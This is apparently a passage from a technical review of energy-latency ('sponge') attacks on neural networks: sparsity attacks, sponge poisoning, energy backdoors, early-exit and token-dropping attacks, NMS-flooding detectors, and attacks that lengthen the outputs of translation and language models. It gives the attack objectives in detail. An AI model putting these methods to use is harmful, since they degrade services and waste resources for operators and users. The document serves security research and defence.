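The last row is the energy-delay product, a common measure of chip efficiency. Because it multiplies energy by latency, it makes the attack look stronger than either factor does alone. Dividing it by the latency factor leaves an energy factor of about 1.1 for small changes and 1.2 for unrestricted ones. The slowdown could still matter in practice. With VGG16, an older and larger classifier, the accelerator normally processes almost 30 images in 600 milliseconds, but it processed 21 under attack.

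These effects are several times larger than those in *Sponge Examples*, probably in large part because the networks differed. On normal images, between 48 and 74 percent of the values in Krithivasan and colleagues' networks were zero, compared with 13 percent for ResNet-18 in *Sponge Examples*. The simulators also differed. Even within one set of tests, the network's layout affected the size of the effect. Ordinary colour photographs contain hardly any zeros, so an attacker can't add work to the first layer, which took 26 percent of the running time in one of the CIFAR-10 networks.

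In one test on handwritten digits, including the second term to keep the label barely weakened the attack. Without the term, the attack reduced the share of zeros by a factor of 1.85 but lowered accuracy by 70 percent. With it, the factor was 1.83 and accuracy did not fall.

Krithivasan and colleagues also tried several simple defences, including setting small values to zero, compressing the image and retraining on attacked images. Setting small values to zero weakened the attack's effect on sparsity by only 6 to 8 percent, even when they allowed accuracy on normal images to fall by 5 percent. The other defences did about as poorly. This counts against the survey's suggestion that common security measures would stop general attacks more easily, although monitoring the chip's energy use might still detect such an attack.

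### Why plain images cost more

Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, noticed that the images produced by both methods in *Sponge Examples* had large areas of nearly uniform colour, as did the ImageNet photographs that left the fewest zeros. Uniform areas leave few zeros because of three operations that many image classifiers repeat from layer to layer.

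The first is convolution, which slides small filters over the image. Each filter responds to a pattern, such as an edge, so on a plain surface most filters give values close to zero. The second is batch normalisation, which rescales those values using averages from training and then shifts them. The third is ReLU, which sets everything negative to zero. For a channel (the output of one filter) with a positive scale, a value $x$ survives all this if it exceeds the threshold

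$$\theta = \mu - \frac{\beta\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}{\gamma}$$

where $\mu$ and $v$ are the mean and variance recorded in training, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

In a channel with a threshold of −0.2, a plain image might give values between −0.1 and 0.1, all of which stay nonzero. A detailed image might give values spread evenly from −2 to 2, of which only 55 percent stay nonzero. With a threshold of +0.2, all of the plain image's values would become zero, while 45 percent of the detailed image's values would stay nonzero. A plain image is therefore a good attack only if most thresholds are negative. Müller and Quiring found that thresholds in common networks are more often negative than positive.

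The explanation can't cover every sparsity attack, because the two small networks that Krithivasan and colleagues describe layer by layer have no batch normalisation. The original VGG16 didn't have it either.

Müller and Quiring turned the finding into two simple attacks. One runs ordinary photographs through a classifier and keeps those that leave the fewest zeros. The other generates images of almost a single colour. On ResNet-18, ordinary photographs left 59 percent of ReLU outputs non-zero, the gradient method 67 percent and the nearly uniform images 71 percent. The uniform images did best on three of the seven networks, and the genetic algorithm or the gradient method was slightly ahead on the other four. Each optimised image took between 20 minutes and more than two hours to make, while the uniform ones took practically no time.

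Anyone who has read the paper can therefore match a gradient attack that needs full access to the model, without understanding batch normalisation. Only discovering why the attack works took expertise. This supports the survey's view that general attacks require less knowledge, and it also means that knowing more about the model added little potency. Plain images are easy to recognise, however. Shumailov and colleagues had already noticed that an attacker could be less conspicuous by sending ordinary photographs from categories that require more computation. For ResNet-18, greenhouses and howler monkeys required the most.

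Müller and Quiring also explain why it is hard for such attacks to reduce sparsity further. The image has less and less influence on deeper layers, and different filters respond to different patterns, so no single image can easily activate them all.

### Putting the attack into the model

An attacker who can interfere with training can make a network expensive on images that nobody has altered. Cinà and colleagues call this sponge poisoning. They had in mind a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier and then checks only its accuracy. The attacker trains the network's weights $w$ to minimise

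$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathcal{L}(x,y,w) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in P} E(x,w)$$

The first sum is the usual training error over the whole dataset $D$. The second is an estimate of energy use over a subset $P$, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. To estimate the energy, they replace each neuron's output $a$ with

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+\sigma}$$

and add up the results. For a small $\sigma$, this is 0 when the neuron is silent and close to 1 when it is active, so the sum is nearly a count of active neurons.

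Cinà and colleagues tested two network designs on three datasets and concluded that poisoning can almost cancel the benefit of a zero-skipping chip. The size of $P$ made little difference, so an attacker who controls only some of the training updates can still succeed. The attacker can also keep energy use below the customer's limit, or reverse the sign of the energy term to train a network that uses less energy than before. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) later applied the attack to phones.

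Lintelo and colleagues proposed SkipSponge in 2024, an attack that needs no training run. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), a paper on spiking networks, says it changes the weights of a finished model directly. According to Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, the attacker chooses layers followed by ReLU, adjusts their biases while watching the accuracy, and keeps the settings that give the best balance. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum. If three sums are −0.3, −0.1 and 0.4, ReLU leaves one non-zero value, and raising the bias by 0.2 leaves two.

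A poisoned model uses more energy on every input, so an owner who measures it before deployment may notice. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, tried to avoid this by making the model use extra energy only when the image contains a trigger, in their case a faint ramp of brightness. They first trained the network with the triggered images in an extra class, so that it learned to tell them apart and to use more neurons on them. They then deleted the extra class and trained the network to label those images correctly, while still pushing energy use up on triggered images and down on the rest.

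All three attacks require the attacker to train the model or edit its weights. That is a lot of access, but a company that trains models for others already has it.

### The attacks side by side

For their survey, Brachemi Meftah and colleagues ran five of these attacks, not including SkipSponge, on ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet. The amplification factors below are the average estimated energy under each attack divided by that of the normal model on normal images.

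| Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | MobileNet-V2, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge images, gradient method | 1.001 | 0.947 | 0.994 | 0.960 |
| Sponge images, genetic algorithm | 1.013 | 1.017 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Nearly uniform images | 1.022 | 1.031 | 0.987 | 1.005 |
| Label-preserving attack | 1.002 | 1.001 | 1.008 | 1.002 |
| Sponge poisoning | 1.006 | 1.009 | 1.010 | 1.024 |
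| Energy backdoor, with trigger | 1.008 | 1.025 | 1.021 | 1.031 |
| Energy backdoor, without trigger | 0.996 | 1.012 | 1.007 | 1.020 |

No attack increased energy use by more than 3.1 percent on average, although the ceilings for these networks are between 1.15 and 1.24. In six of the 16 tests of altered or generated images, the attack lowered energy use. The gradient method did so in three of its four tests, by as much as 5.3 percent. Uniform images worked best on ResNet-18, but on MobileNet-V2 with CIFAR-10 they lowered energy use by 1.3 percent compared with normal images.

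The backdoor has the highest factors on MobileNet-V2, but part of that increase occurs even without the trigger. On Tiny ImageNet images without a trigger, the backdoored MobileNet-V2 used 2 percent more energy than the normal model. In all four tests, adding the trigger raised the backdoored model's energy use by only 1.1 to 1.4 percent. The backdoor also lowered MobileNet-V2's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 69.4 to 60.7 percent, which an owner might notice sooner than the extra energy use.

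The label-preserving attack was much weaker here than in Krithivasan and colleagues' tests, and it didn't reliably preserve labels. On MobileNet-V2 with CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 94 to 21 percent while energy use rose 0.8 percent. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues suggest replacing the attack's search procedure with projected gradient descent, a standard method for finding small harmful changes to an image. The networks also had far fewer zeros to remove than the older ones.

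Sponge poisoning also fell short of its original results. Its average increase of 0.6 to 2.4 percent cancelled only a small part of the savings from zero-skipping. The datasets overlap only partly, so the shortfall may reflect the networks and training settings as much as the attack itself.

### Why repeat tests disagree

At first sight, Müller and Quiring had more success reproducing the image results from *Sponge Examples*. They reimplemented both methods, ran them on the same seven network designs and compared the share of non-zero ReLU outputs with the published values. The average difference was 0.038 for the genetic algorithm and 0.023 for the gradient method. They judged these differences small and took them as a sign that their set-up was sound.

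The differences are small compared with the shares themselves, which mostly lie between 0.4 and 0.7, but not compared with the effect of the attack. The genetic algorithm raised the share over ordinary photographs by an average of only 0.011 in *Sponge Examples*, but by 0.071 in Müller and Quiring's version. The average increases from the gradient method were closer, at 0.047 and 0.060. The repeat therefore confirmed that both attacks can remove zeros, but not how well the genetic algorithm does so.

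The survey's results are harder to reconcile with either. Its figures for sponge images match those in the backdoor paper, for which Brachemi Meftah and colleagues used Müller and Quiring's published code. With the same code, the gradient method thus worked on all seven ImageNet classifiers but failed in three of four tests on smaller images.

One explanation for the failures is the starting point. The program begins with random noise, which leaves more zeros than a photograph does, so the search has to remove the extra zeros just to match a photograph. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attribute the failures to L-BFGS's known sensitivity to where it starts, and the spread of their results supports them. Of 100 images made for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, the worst used 5.9 percent less energy than the average normal image, and the best used 1.3 percent more. An attacker could send only the best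 image, so the average understates what the method can do. On MobileNet-V2 with CIFAR-10, however, even the best image used less energy than the average normal one.

The objective may have made matters worse, since it also rewards the search for making active neurons stronger.

The trained networks also differed. The survey's classifiers learned from small images, and their thresholds after batch normalisation may be negative less often than those of the ImageNet classifiers. That would explain why uniform images, which are made without a search that could fail, also lowered energy use on one of the survey's classifiers.

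Finally, the effects are small compared with the ordinary variation between images. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, the normal test image that used the most energy used 3.9 percent more than the one that used the least, and 2.0 percent more than the average. The best attack in that column of the table, which used nearly uniform images, increased energy use by 2.2 percent. An attacker who picked the most energy-intensive test image would have done almost as well, and an experimenter who chose energy-intensive test images as the baseline would have seen little or no effect from the attack.

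## Laboratory tests of specialised attacks

Specialised attacks have usually raised resource use by far more than the few percent that sparsity attacks added on ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2. On the models they were designed for, the attacks below reached amplification factors from about 1.2, which some sparsity attacks have matched, to more than ten. Nearly all of them need white-box access, because the attacker uses the model's weights to calculate which small changes to an input would increase the resources needed to process it.

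### Early exits

Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, first tested early-exit networks with existing attacks that make classifiers give wrong answers. Most of these attacks had little effect on the amount of computation or made the network stop sooner, because an early-exit network stops once its confidence in an answer is high enough, even if the answer is wrong.

Their own attack, DeepSloth, makes the exits uncertain instead. The attacker looks for a small change $v$ to the image $x$ that minimises

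$$\sum_{i<K}\mathcal{L}_{ce}\big(F_i(x+v),\,u\big)$$

where $F_i$ is the list of class probabilities at exit $i$, $K$ is the number of exits including the normal output at the end, and $u$ gives every class the same probability. The cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$ is smallest when the two lists match. With ten classes, a perfect attack would leave each exit 10 percent sure of every class, and the image would run through the whole network. Besides the weights, the attacker needs to know where the exits are and needs a way to alter images before they reach the network, for example through a compromised camera.

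Hong and colleagues measure the damage by a network's "efficacy", the area under a curve that plots the fraction of images that have left the network against the share of its full computation used. One minus the efficacy is roughly the share of the full computation that an average image uses. VGG-16 had an efficacy of 0.77 on normal CIFAR-10 images, so it used about 23 percent of its full computation. The attack lowered the efficacy to 0.01 and raised the share to 99 percent, increasing computation by a factor of about 4.3. The table applies the same conversion to all three networks, with exits set to lose little accuracy.

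| Network | CIFAR-10: share of full cost, normal and attacked | Factor | Tiny ImageNet: share of full cost, normal and attacked | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet | 11%, 94% | 8.5 | 36%, 94% | 2.6 |
| VGG-16 | 23%, 99% | 4.3 | 61%, 100% | 1.6 |
| MobileNet | 17%, 99% | 5.8 | 58%, 98% | 1.7 |

DeepSloth cancelled nearly all the savings from early exits in every test, so the factors differ mainly because the networks normally stop at different points. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and harder images, fewer of which exit early.

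The basic attack also cut VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88 to 13 percent, which an operator would soon notice. Hong and colleagues then changed the target $u$ to favour the correct class slightly. Accuracy stayed at 81 percent and efficacy still fell to 0.02, so hiding the attack barely reduced its potency.

Using one fixed change for all images weakened the attack much more. VGG-16's efficacy then fell only from 0.77 to 0.62 and MSDNet's from 0.89 to 0.85, corresponding to factors of about 1.7 and 1.4.

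As a defence, the researchers trained VGG-16 on attacked images. Training on a mixture of DeepSloth images and ordinary adversarial images reduced the factor from 4.3 to about 1.7. Part of that reduction came from a larger denominator, because the defended network used 39 percent of its full computation on normal images instead of 23 percent. It was also less accurate, at 73 percent.

Hong and colleagues write that DeepSloth amplifies latency by 1.5 to 5 times when a small device and a cloud server share the work. They compare the added delay with the roughly 2 milliseconds that the attacker spends on each image, not with the normal latency, so this range does not contradict the 22-fold increase on CIFAR-10 described earlier.

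### Skipped layers and channels

In a network that skips layers, each gate calculates a score from the input, and the network runs the layer only if the score exceeds a threshold. ILFO, published in 2020, was one of the first attacks on such networks. According to Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, it defines a target state in which every block is active and minimises

$$\|\delta\| + \lambda\sum_l D\big(a^{(l)}(x+\delta),\,a^{(l)}_{\text{target}}\big)$$

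where $\delta$ is the change to the image and $D$ measures how far layer $l$ is from its target state. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much visible change the attacker accepts in return for more computation.

GradAuto (2022) extended the idea to networks that skip individual channels as well as whole layers. It works on the gates themselves and minimises the size of the change plus

$$\sum_l \lambda_l\,\max\big(\tau_l - G_l(x+\delta),\,0\big)$$

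Here $G_l$ is the score of gate $l$ and $\tau_l$ is its threshold. Suppose two gates have scores of 0.3 and 0.8 and both need 0.5 to open. The closed gate adds 0.2 to the sum and the open one adds nothing, so the search does not push an open gate's score further above its threshold. The weights $\lambda_l$ are larger for layers that take more computation.

On average, GradAuto restored all the operations that the network's gates had saved, which would double the computation of a network that normally skips half its operations. The attacker has to know the gates, their thresholds and the weights behind them. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues accept that GradAuto is more general than ILFO but point out that it still works only on networks with gates.

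### Discarded image tokens

Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues (2024), in *DeSparsify*, attacked three designs of adaptive vision transformer and needed a separate objective for each, because the designs choose which tokens to drop in different ways:

- ATS gives the tokens in each block scores that add up to one and lays them end to end on a line. It then keeps the tokens found at evenly spaced points. With four tokens, four points and scores of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, three points land on the same token and only two tokens survive. If all scores are 0.25, all four survive. The attack therefore minimises the distance between the scores and a uniform distribution.
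- AdaViT contains small decision networks that answer yes or no for each token, each attention head and each part of a block. If $M_i$ is a decision, with 1 for yes, the attack minimises the average of $(M_i-1)^2$.
- For A-ViT, the attack works on the halting scores. If $h_j^l$ is the score that token $j$ receives in block $l$, the attack pushes the running total $\sum_l h_j^l$ towards zero.

Each objective also includes a term that keeps the transformer's class probabilities close to those for the original image.

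SlowFormer, from the same year, uses a small square patch that the attacker optimises once and pastes over the same part of every image. The table compares the operation counts that Yehezkel and colleagues measured for changes tailored to each image with the counts for SlowFormer given in *A Survey of Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer*.

| Design | DeSparsify: savings cancelled | DeSparsify: factor | SlowFormer: savings cancelled | SlowFormer: factor |
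|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ViT | 100% | 1.29 | 100% | 1.24 |
| ATS | 74% | 1.36 | 60% | 1.29 |
| AdaViT | 44% | 1.45 | 40% | 1.42 |

Ranking the designs by the share of savings cancelled reverses the order given by amplification factor. Both attacks cancelled everything A-ViT saved, which makes it look the most vulnerable by the first measure, but it normally saves so little that its operation count rose the least. Yehezkel and colleagues write that the attack on ATS increased operations by 74 percent, but their own counts, 3.09 billion normally and 4.20 billion under attack, give an increase of 36 percent.

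The two attacks differ more in how easily an operator would notice them. DeSparsify lowered accuracy by about one percentage point at most, while SlowFormer's patch reduced it by more than 76 percent. When Yehezkel and colleagues used a single faint change for all images, the factors for the three designs fell to between 1.07 and 1.20.

The results also show why an attack may not reach the maximum possible computation. AdaViT uses no tokens in three of its blocks on normal images, and DeSparsify couldn't make it use any there. In the other blocks, the attack activated as many tokens as possible. A-ViT's halting score comes from a single neuron, which the researchers think made it easy to control. With ATS, images that normally take little computation were the most vulnerable. Their average computation rose from 2.7 billion to 4.2 billion operations, compared with a rise from 3.3 billion to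 3.9 billion for images that normally take more.

Only the attack on ATS had a real effect on the hardware. The software for A-ViT and AdaViT sets discarded tokens to zero but still processes them, so attacked images took almost the same time and energy as normal ones. Yehezkel and colleagues calculated the operation counts as if the software removed these tokens.

On an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, the attack raised the energy use of a transformer with ATS by a factor of 1.7 and its running time by a factor of 1.08. The transformer without ATS, which drops no tokens, used only 1.13 times as much energy as the unattacked ATS version and ran faster. The attacked version therefore used about 50% more energy than the transformer without ATS. An attack can use more energy than switching off every saving would, because choosing the tokens also takes work.

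Yehezkel and colleagues capped the number of tokens admitted to each block at that block's normal average. This cut the attacked ATS model's computation from 4.20 to 3.17 billion operations without reducing accuracy on normal images.

### Solver steps

AntiNODE makes the solver in a neural ODE take smaller steps, and therefore more of them. It looks for a change $\delta$ that minimises

$$H_{\text{avg}}(x+\delta)+\lambda\,\|\delta\|$$

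where $H_{\text{avg}}$ is a weighted average of the solver's step sizes. The attack reportedly raised latency by 335 percent, a factor of 4.35. If latency grows in proportion to the number of steps, the average step must have shrunk to about a quarter of its normal size.

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues judge that attacks on neural ODEs could increase energy use more than sparsity attacks could, but only in systems that use neural ODEs.

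### Why the objectives are not interchangeable

Each of these objectives depends on a quantity that other adaptive networks may not have. DeepSloth needs class probabilities from several exits, but a network that skips layers normally has only one classifier, at the end. GradAuto needs gate scores, which a neural ODE lacks. An attacker can still feed the finished image to another kind of network, but the search did not optimise it to increase that network's computation.

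Similar mechanisms can also respond to different properties of the token scores. ATS keeps the most tokens when their importance scores are equal, while A-ViT keeps the most when their halting scores are low. An image could give every token the same importance score in ATS and the same high halting score in A-ViT. ATS would then keep every token, and A-ViT would drop them all early.

Some early-exit language models stop once several exits in a row give the same answer, regardless of their confidence. DeepSloth's objective might leave every exit with low confidence but still favouring the same class, and such a model would stop anyway. SAME, a 2023 attack described by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, adds a term that makes each exit's answer differ from the previous one.

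However, an attack designed for one mechanism can partly work on another. Hong and colleagues fed DeepSloth images made for MSDNet to SkipNet, a network that skips layers and has no early exits. SkipNet normally saved about half its operations, but it saved only about 32 percent on these images. The attack therefore increased its computation by a factor of nearly 1.4, out of a possible maximum of about 2. The researchers concluded that the two mechanisms have more in common than people had assumed, but they did not identify what the mechanisms share.

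### Phantom objects

Shapira and colleagues turned to NMS after their sparsity attack failed on YOLO. Their new attack, Phantom Sponges, adds one fixed pattern to every image, so an attacker can prepare it in advance and apply it to live video. The attacker needs a copy of the detector and a collection of similar images. The images don't need labels, because the attack takes the detector's normal output as its reference. The search minimises the average over these images of

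$$\lambda_1\,\ell_{\text{objects}}+\lambda_2\,\ell_{\text{area}}+\lambda_3\,\ell_{\text{original}}$$

The objects term increases the number of boxes that enter NMS. Each box below the detector's confidence threshold adds its shortfall to the term. If the threshold is 0.25, a box with a confidence of 0.10 adds 0.15 and a box with 0.60 adds nothing. The search therefore tries to push more boxes over the threshold rather than make the accepted ones more confident.

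The area term is the average area of the accepted boxes. Smaller boxes overlap less, so NMS deletes fewer of them in each round.

The last term, $\ell_{\text{original}}$, protects the objects that the detector finds in the unaltered image. For each one, it measures how poorly the best-matching box in the attacked image overlaps with the original box. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe this term as pushing candidate boxes apart, but the area term serves that purpose.

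The attack also has to take account of object classes, because basic NMS only compares boxes within a class. Ten thousand boxes make about 50 million pairs if they all belong to one class, but only 620,000 if they are spread evenly over 80 classes. Shapira and colleagues therefore made all the phantom objects cars. A common variant of NMS processes all classes together, and the choice of class made little difference there.

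The pattern was trained on 1,500 driving images and tested on 500 others. Slowing the detector down conflicted with preserving its detections. A moderate version sent about 9,000 boxes to NMS and raised the total running time by 45 percent, while the detector still found 77 percent of the original objects. The strongest version caused the 17-fold slowdown of NMS mentioned earlier, but the detector found only 18 percent of the original objects. Patterns of random noise did not slow NMS.

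The moderate version works best on driving scenes because they have similar layouts. It puts most phantom objects at the sides of the image, where real objects are less common. In a general collection of photographs, objects can be anywhere, and the same settings produced only 3,000 boxes, so NMS took 5.4 milliseconds instead of 13.

Later attacks faced the same trade-off between slowing a model and preserving its detections. Groundswell, an attack reviewed by Gu and colleagues, places phantom objects where they interfere little with real ones. Its most aggressive version multiplied the total latency of a small YOLOv5 model by 2.7 and preserved 18 percent of the original detections. A less conspicuous version multiplied latency by about 1.6 and preserved 64 percent.

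Chen and colleagues simplified the objective. Their timing tests had shown that the number of boxes entering NMS matters much more than how many survive, so Overload drops the area term and makes no attempt to protect the original detections. It simply maximises

$$\sum_i f\big(c_i(x+\delta)\big)$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence of box $i$ and $f$ is an increasing function.

Overload also directs the search to parts of the image with room for more objects. It divides the image into a grid and counts the boxes in each cell. If a cell is crowded, or if further changes there produce no new boxes, the attack reduces that cell's weight in the next round, so most of the remaining changes go to emptier cells. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe this method as a way to reduce overlap, but Chen and colleagues use it mainly to create more boxes.

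Overload slowed a small YOLOv5 model running on an Nvidia Jetson NX, a small board for devices such as robots and cameras. Over 1,000 photographs, the median time for the network and non-maximum suppression together rose from 16.4 to 217.8 milliseconds, a factor of 13. In a separate test of a full pipeline, the average time rose from 23 to 230 milliseconds, and the frame rate fell from 43.5 to 4.3 images per second. The average was 81 milliseconds when only a quarter of the images were attacked, so an attacker who can alter only some of the images can still slow the system considerably. The slowdown factor was lower on larger graphics cards.

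To check that the number of surviving boxes has little effect on the time taken, Chen and colleagues varied how much overlap NMS allows. The median number of surviving boxes rose from about 550 at the strictest setting to more than 24,000 at the loosest, while the median time rose only from 200 to 245 milliseconds.

The number of boxes doesn't explain all the differences in time. In the main test, one attacked image with 23,112 boxes took 122 milliseconds and another with 24,335 took 264. If time grew with the square of the number of boxes, the second image would have taken only about 11 percent longer. Something else, perhaps the state of the board during the measurement, must have had a large effect.

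Overload does little to avoid notice. The detector's mean average precision, a standard measure that penalises both missed and invented objects, fell below 0.001. The detector still found 44 percent of the original objects, more than under the strongest version of Phantom Sponges, although Overload produced slightly more boxes and changed the image less. Chen and colleagues warn against reading too much into this comparison because the attacks had different goals and limits.

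In *Beyond PhantomSponges*, Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024) made the original objective more complicated by replacing the area term with the average overlap between all pairs of boxes. If this took too much memory for an image, their program used the area term instead.

They describe their attack as up to 550 percent more effective than Phantom Sponges, but this figure compares NMS time under attack with NMS time on normal images. On the small YOLOv5 model, NMS time rose from 0.8 to 5.2 milliseconds, a factor of 6.5, and total time from 9.5 to 14.2 milliseconds, a factor of 1.5. With the same weights on the three terms, the original attack had no effect.

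With other weights, the original attack, Phantom Sponges, did slightly better than the new version. At their strongest, Phantom Sponges raised NMS time on the small model to 7.5 milliseconds and the new version raised it to 7.2. The new version preserved more of the original objects in those two tests, 51 percent compared with 40 percent. On the large YOLOv5 model, Phantom Sponges again caused the greatest slowdown, and the new version again preserved more objects. Two blocks of the published results for the medium model repeat those of other models, evidently by mistake, so they can't be used to compare the two attacks.

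Both attacks depend on the exact position of the pattern's pixels. Schoof and colleagues changed the height of attacked images by a random amount before passing them to the detector. On the large model, reducing the height cut NMS time under the new attack from 11.2 to 1.1 milliseconds, its normal level.

Attacks on detectors give mixed support to the idea that potency requires expertise. Chen and colleagues needed a good understanding of NMS to find the weakness and see which terms were unnecessary, but the resulting attack was simpler than its predecessor and produced more boxes.

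### Longer outputs

NMTSloth, published in 2022, makes translation systems write longer outputs by changing a few characters or words of the input. It tries to delay the end token by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(p_i^{\text{end}}+p_i^{o_i}\big)$$

where $n$ is the length of the output, $p_i^{\text{end}}$ is the probability of the end token at position $i$, and $p_i^{o_i}$ is the probability of the token that the model actually chose there. Including the chosen token may seem odd, since only the end token stops the decoder. But each token depends on those before it, and a translation that follows its usual course tends to reach its usual end. Making the chosen tokens less likely helps to steer the model away from that course.

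Text can't be changed smoothly, so NMTSloth needs a different kind of search, which Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe in three stages. First, the attacker uses the model's weights to find the input tokens that most influence the objective. The attacker then generates variants of the sentence by altering characters, replacing words or changing the structure, and finally keeps the variant that increases latency the most.

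Reported increases in CPU latency range from 85 to 3,153 percent, or factors of 1.85 to 32.5. The highest factor is close to the ceiling of about 31 estimated earlier for a model that normally writes 20 tokens and may write 500. The lowest is in the range of attacks on adaptive networks, so even attacks that use this mechanism aren't always very potent.

NICGSlowDown applies the same idea to image captioning by making small changes to pixels. These changes lower the probability of the end token and weaken the dependence between output tokens. The attack penalises a change to the image only when it exceeds a set limit. In the captioning test described at the beginning, which used this kind of attack, the average caption became nearly six times as long. SlothSpeech does the same with sound, and also raises the probability of the second most likely token at each step to disturb the usual sequence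 of words.

Verbose Images (2024) targets larger models that can answer questions about a picture as well as describe it. Besides delaying the end token and weakening the dependence between tokens, it makes the output more varied. The model represents each token it writes as a list of numbers, and the attack collects these lists as the rows of a matrix and tries to raise the matrix's rank. When the output is repetitive, many rows are nearly the same and the rank is low, meaning that a few rows contain almost all the information. LoopLLM, described earlier, also prolongs the output, but it does so by trapping the model in repetition.

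Engorgio uses the wording of the prompt to delay a large language model's end token. It reportedly made outputs 2 to 13 times as long as normal. As with NMTSloth, this factor depends as much on the model's usual and maximum output lengths as on the attack.

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues acknowledge that NMTSloth's strategy could extend to any language model with a decoder. A large share of the models in use today have one, so at least this specialised method is widely reusable.

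### Sparsity and specialised attacks on the same network

Yehezkel and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They ran both DeSparsify and a sponge attack, which tries to increase a network's internal activity, on the same three transformers. Under the sponge attack, the number of operations stayed almost the same for ATS and AdaViT and fell from 3.57 to 3.27 billion for A-ViT. With ATS, the sponge images increased the graphics card's energy use by 7 percent, compared with more than 70 percent for DeSparsify.

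This shows that a sparsity attack is a poor substitute for an attack on token dropping, but not which would cause more damage on hardware that suits both. The operation counts include multiplications by zero, and an ordinary graphics card generally performs them, so neither measure can capture the savings that a sparsity attack is meant to cancel.

The failed sparsity attack on YOLO is no better a comparison, because Shapira and colleagues give no measurements of it in their main text.

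A fair test would need a system vulnerable to both attacks, such as a detector whose network has many zero activations that an attack could make nonzero and whose boxes still go through NMS. The detector would have to run on a zero-skipping chip. The test would set the same limit on changes to the image for both attacks and measure total energy or latency. None of these studies ran such a test.

Comparing results across papers can't replace such a test, because the papers measure different things. Overload's factor of 13 is for latency on a small board, DeepSloth's 8.5 is an estimate for operations in a network that normally uses a ninth of its full computation, and Engorgio's 13 is for output length. The sparsity attacks that added only a few percent of energy ran on networks that couldn't be made to use much more. The gap between the large and small increases is real, but it reflects both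 how closely the attacks fit their targets and how wasteful the targets' worst cases are.

Apart from DeepSloth's test on SkipNet, these factors also come from tests in which the attacker optimised the input on the same model that later processed it. An outsider attacking a commercial service would rarely have that advantage.

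## Experiments on transfer between networks

An attacker who can't inspect the target network has to prepare the input on another one. For such an attacker, the most important kind of generality is whether the input still slows the target. Specialised attacks have usually lost most of their effect in such tests, and some have lost all of it. Sparsity attacks have remained more effective, although researchers have tested them mainly on closely related networks.

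### Measuring transfer

In a transfer experiment, the researcher uses full access to a surrogate network to make attack inputs. The researcher then feeds these inputs, unchanged, to a second network and compares the resources it uses on them with those it uses on the unaltered originals. A careful researcher also attacks the second network directly, to measure how much of the attack's effect is lost in transfer.

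Haque, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AntiNODE*, used two measures for their attack on neural ODEs. One is the share of inputs that still slow the second model, and the other is the average slowdown there. For $n$ inputs, where $x_i$ is an original, $x_i'$ its attacked version and $M_B$ the cost on the second model, they can be written as

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : M_B(x_i') > M_B(x_i)\}, \qquad E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_B(x_i')-M_B(x_i)}{M_B(x_i)}$$

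where $\#$ counts the inputs that meet the condition. Suppose that ten attacked images each raise the cost by 2 percent. $P$ is then 100 percent, but $E$ is only 2 percent. If two images double the cost and the other eight do nothing, both measures are 20 percent. An attacker who can time the target would prefer the second set, because they could keep the two good images and discard the rest. A high $P$ can also mean little if the researcher measures cost with a clock, since random variation alone would make about half of all harmless images look slower.

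Neither measure includes the result of a direct attack. If $A_{\text{direct}}$ is the amplification factor of an attack made on the target itself and $A_{\text{transfer}}$ is the factor after transfer, the share of the effect that survives is

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{transfer}}-1}{A_{\text{direct}}-1}$$

The formula subtracts 1 because a factor of 1 means no slowdown, so an attack whose factor falls from 5 to 2 keeps a quarter of its effect.

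Papers also use "transfer" for reusing an attack method rather than a finished input. An attacker might learn from one network which component to target, then make a new attack on a second network. This saves effort but usually requires access to the second network.

### Images that remove zeros

Krithivasan and colleagues needed transfer because their black-box attacker sees only the target's labels and confidence scores, which don't reveal how many neurons output zero. They used one CIFAR-10 network to make the images, reducing its share of zeros by a factor of 1.56, and then ran the images on three other small networks. The reduction there was only 10 to 12 percent lower than when each network was attacked directly.

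The images did not keep their labels when transferred to other networks, and accuracy fell by nearly 60 percent. To keep a label, the attacker has to steer the image towards one particular class. Earlier research had found that such steering transfers poorly, whereas an image that causes any error on one network often causes an error on others too.

Krithivasan and colleagues therefore split the attack into two stages. In the first, the attacker removes as many zeros as possible on the surrogate and ignores the label. If the target then gives a different label from the original, the attacker queries it with many slightly different versions of the image and uses the changes in its confidence scores to work out how to restore the label. This second stage changed the sparsity by no more than 2 percent.

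With no limit on visible changes, the two-stage attack reduced the share of zeros by factors of 1.43 to 1.67 on four networks. It raised latency on the simulated accelerator by factors of 1.24 to 1.5, compared with 1.37 to 1.59 for the direct attack. Most of the effect therefore transferred, but the surrogates were similar to their targets. The surrogate for VGG-16 was VGG-19, which has the same design plus three layers, and the surrogate for the smaller networks was also a small stack of convolutional layers. The second stage also needs many queries and the target's confidence scores. An attacker without them can slow the target only with inputs that it also misclassifies.

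Surrogate networks that were more vulnerable to the direct attack usually produced images that transferred better. In one case, the images removed more zeros on the target than on the surrogate.

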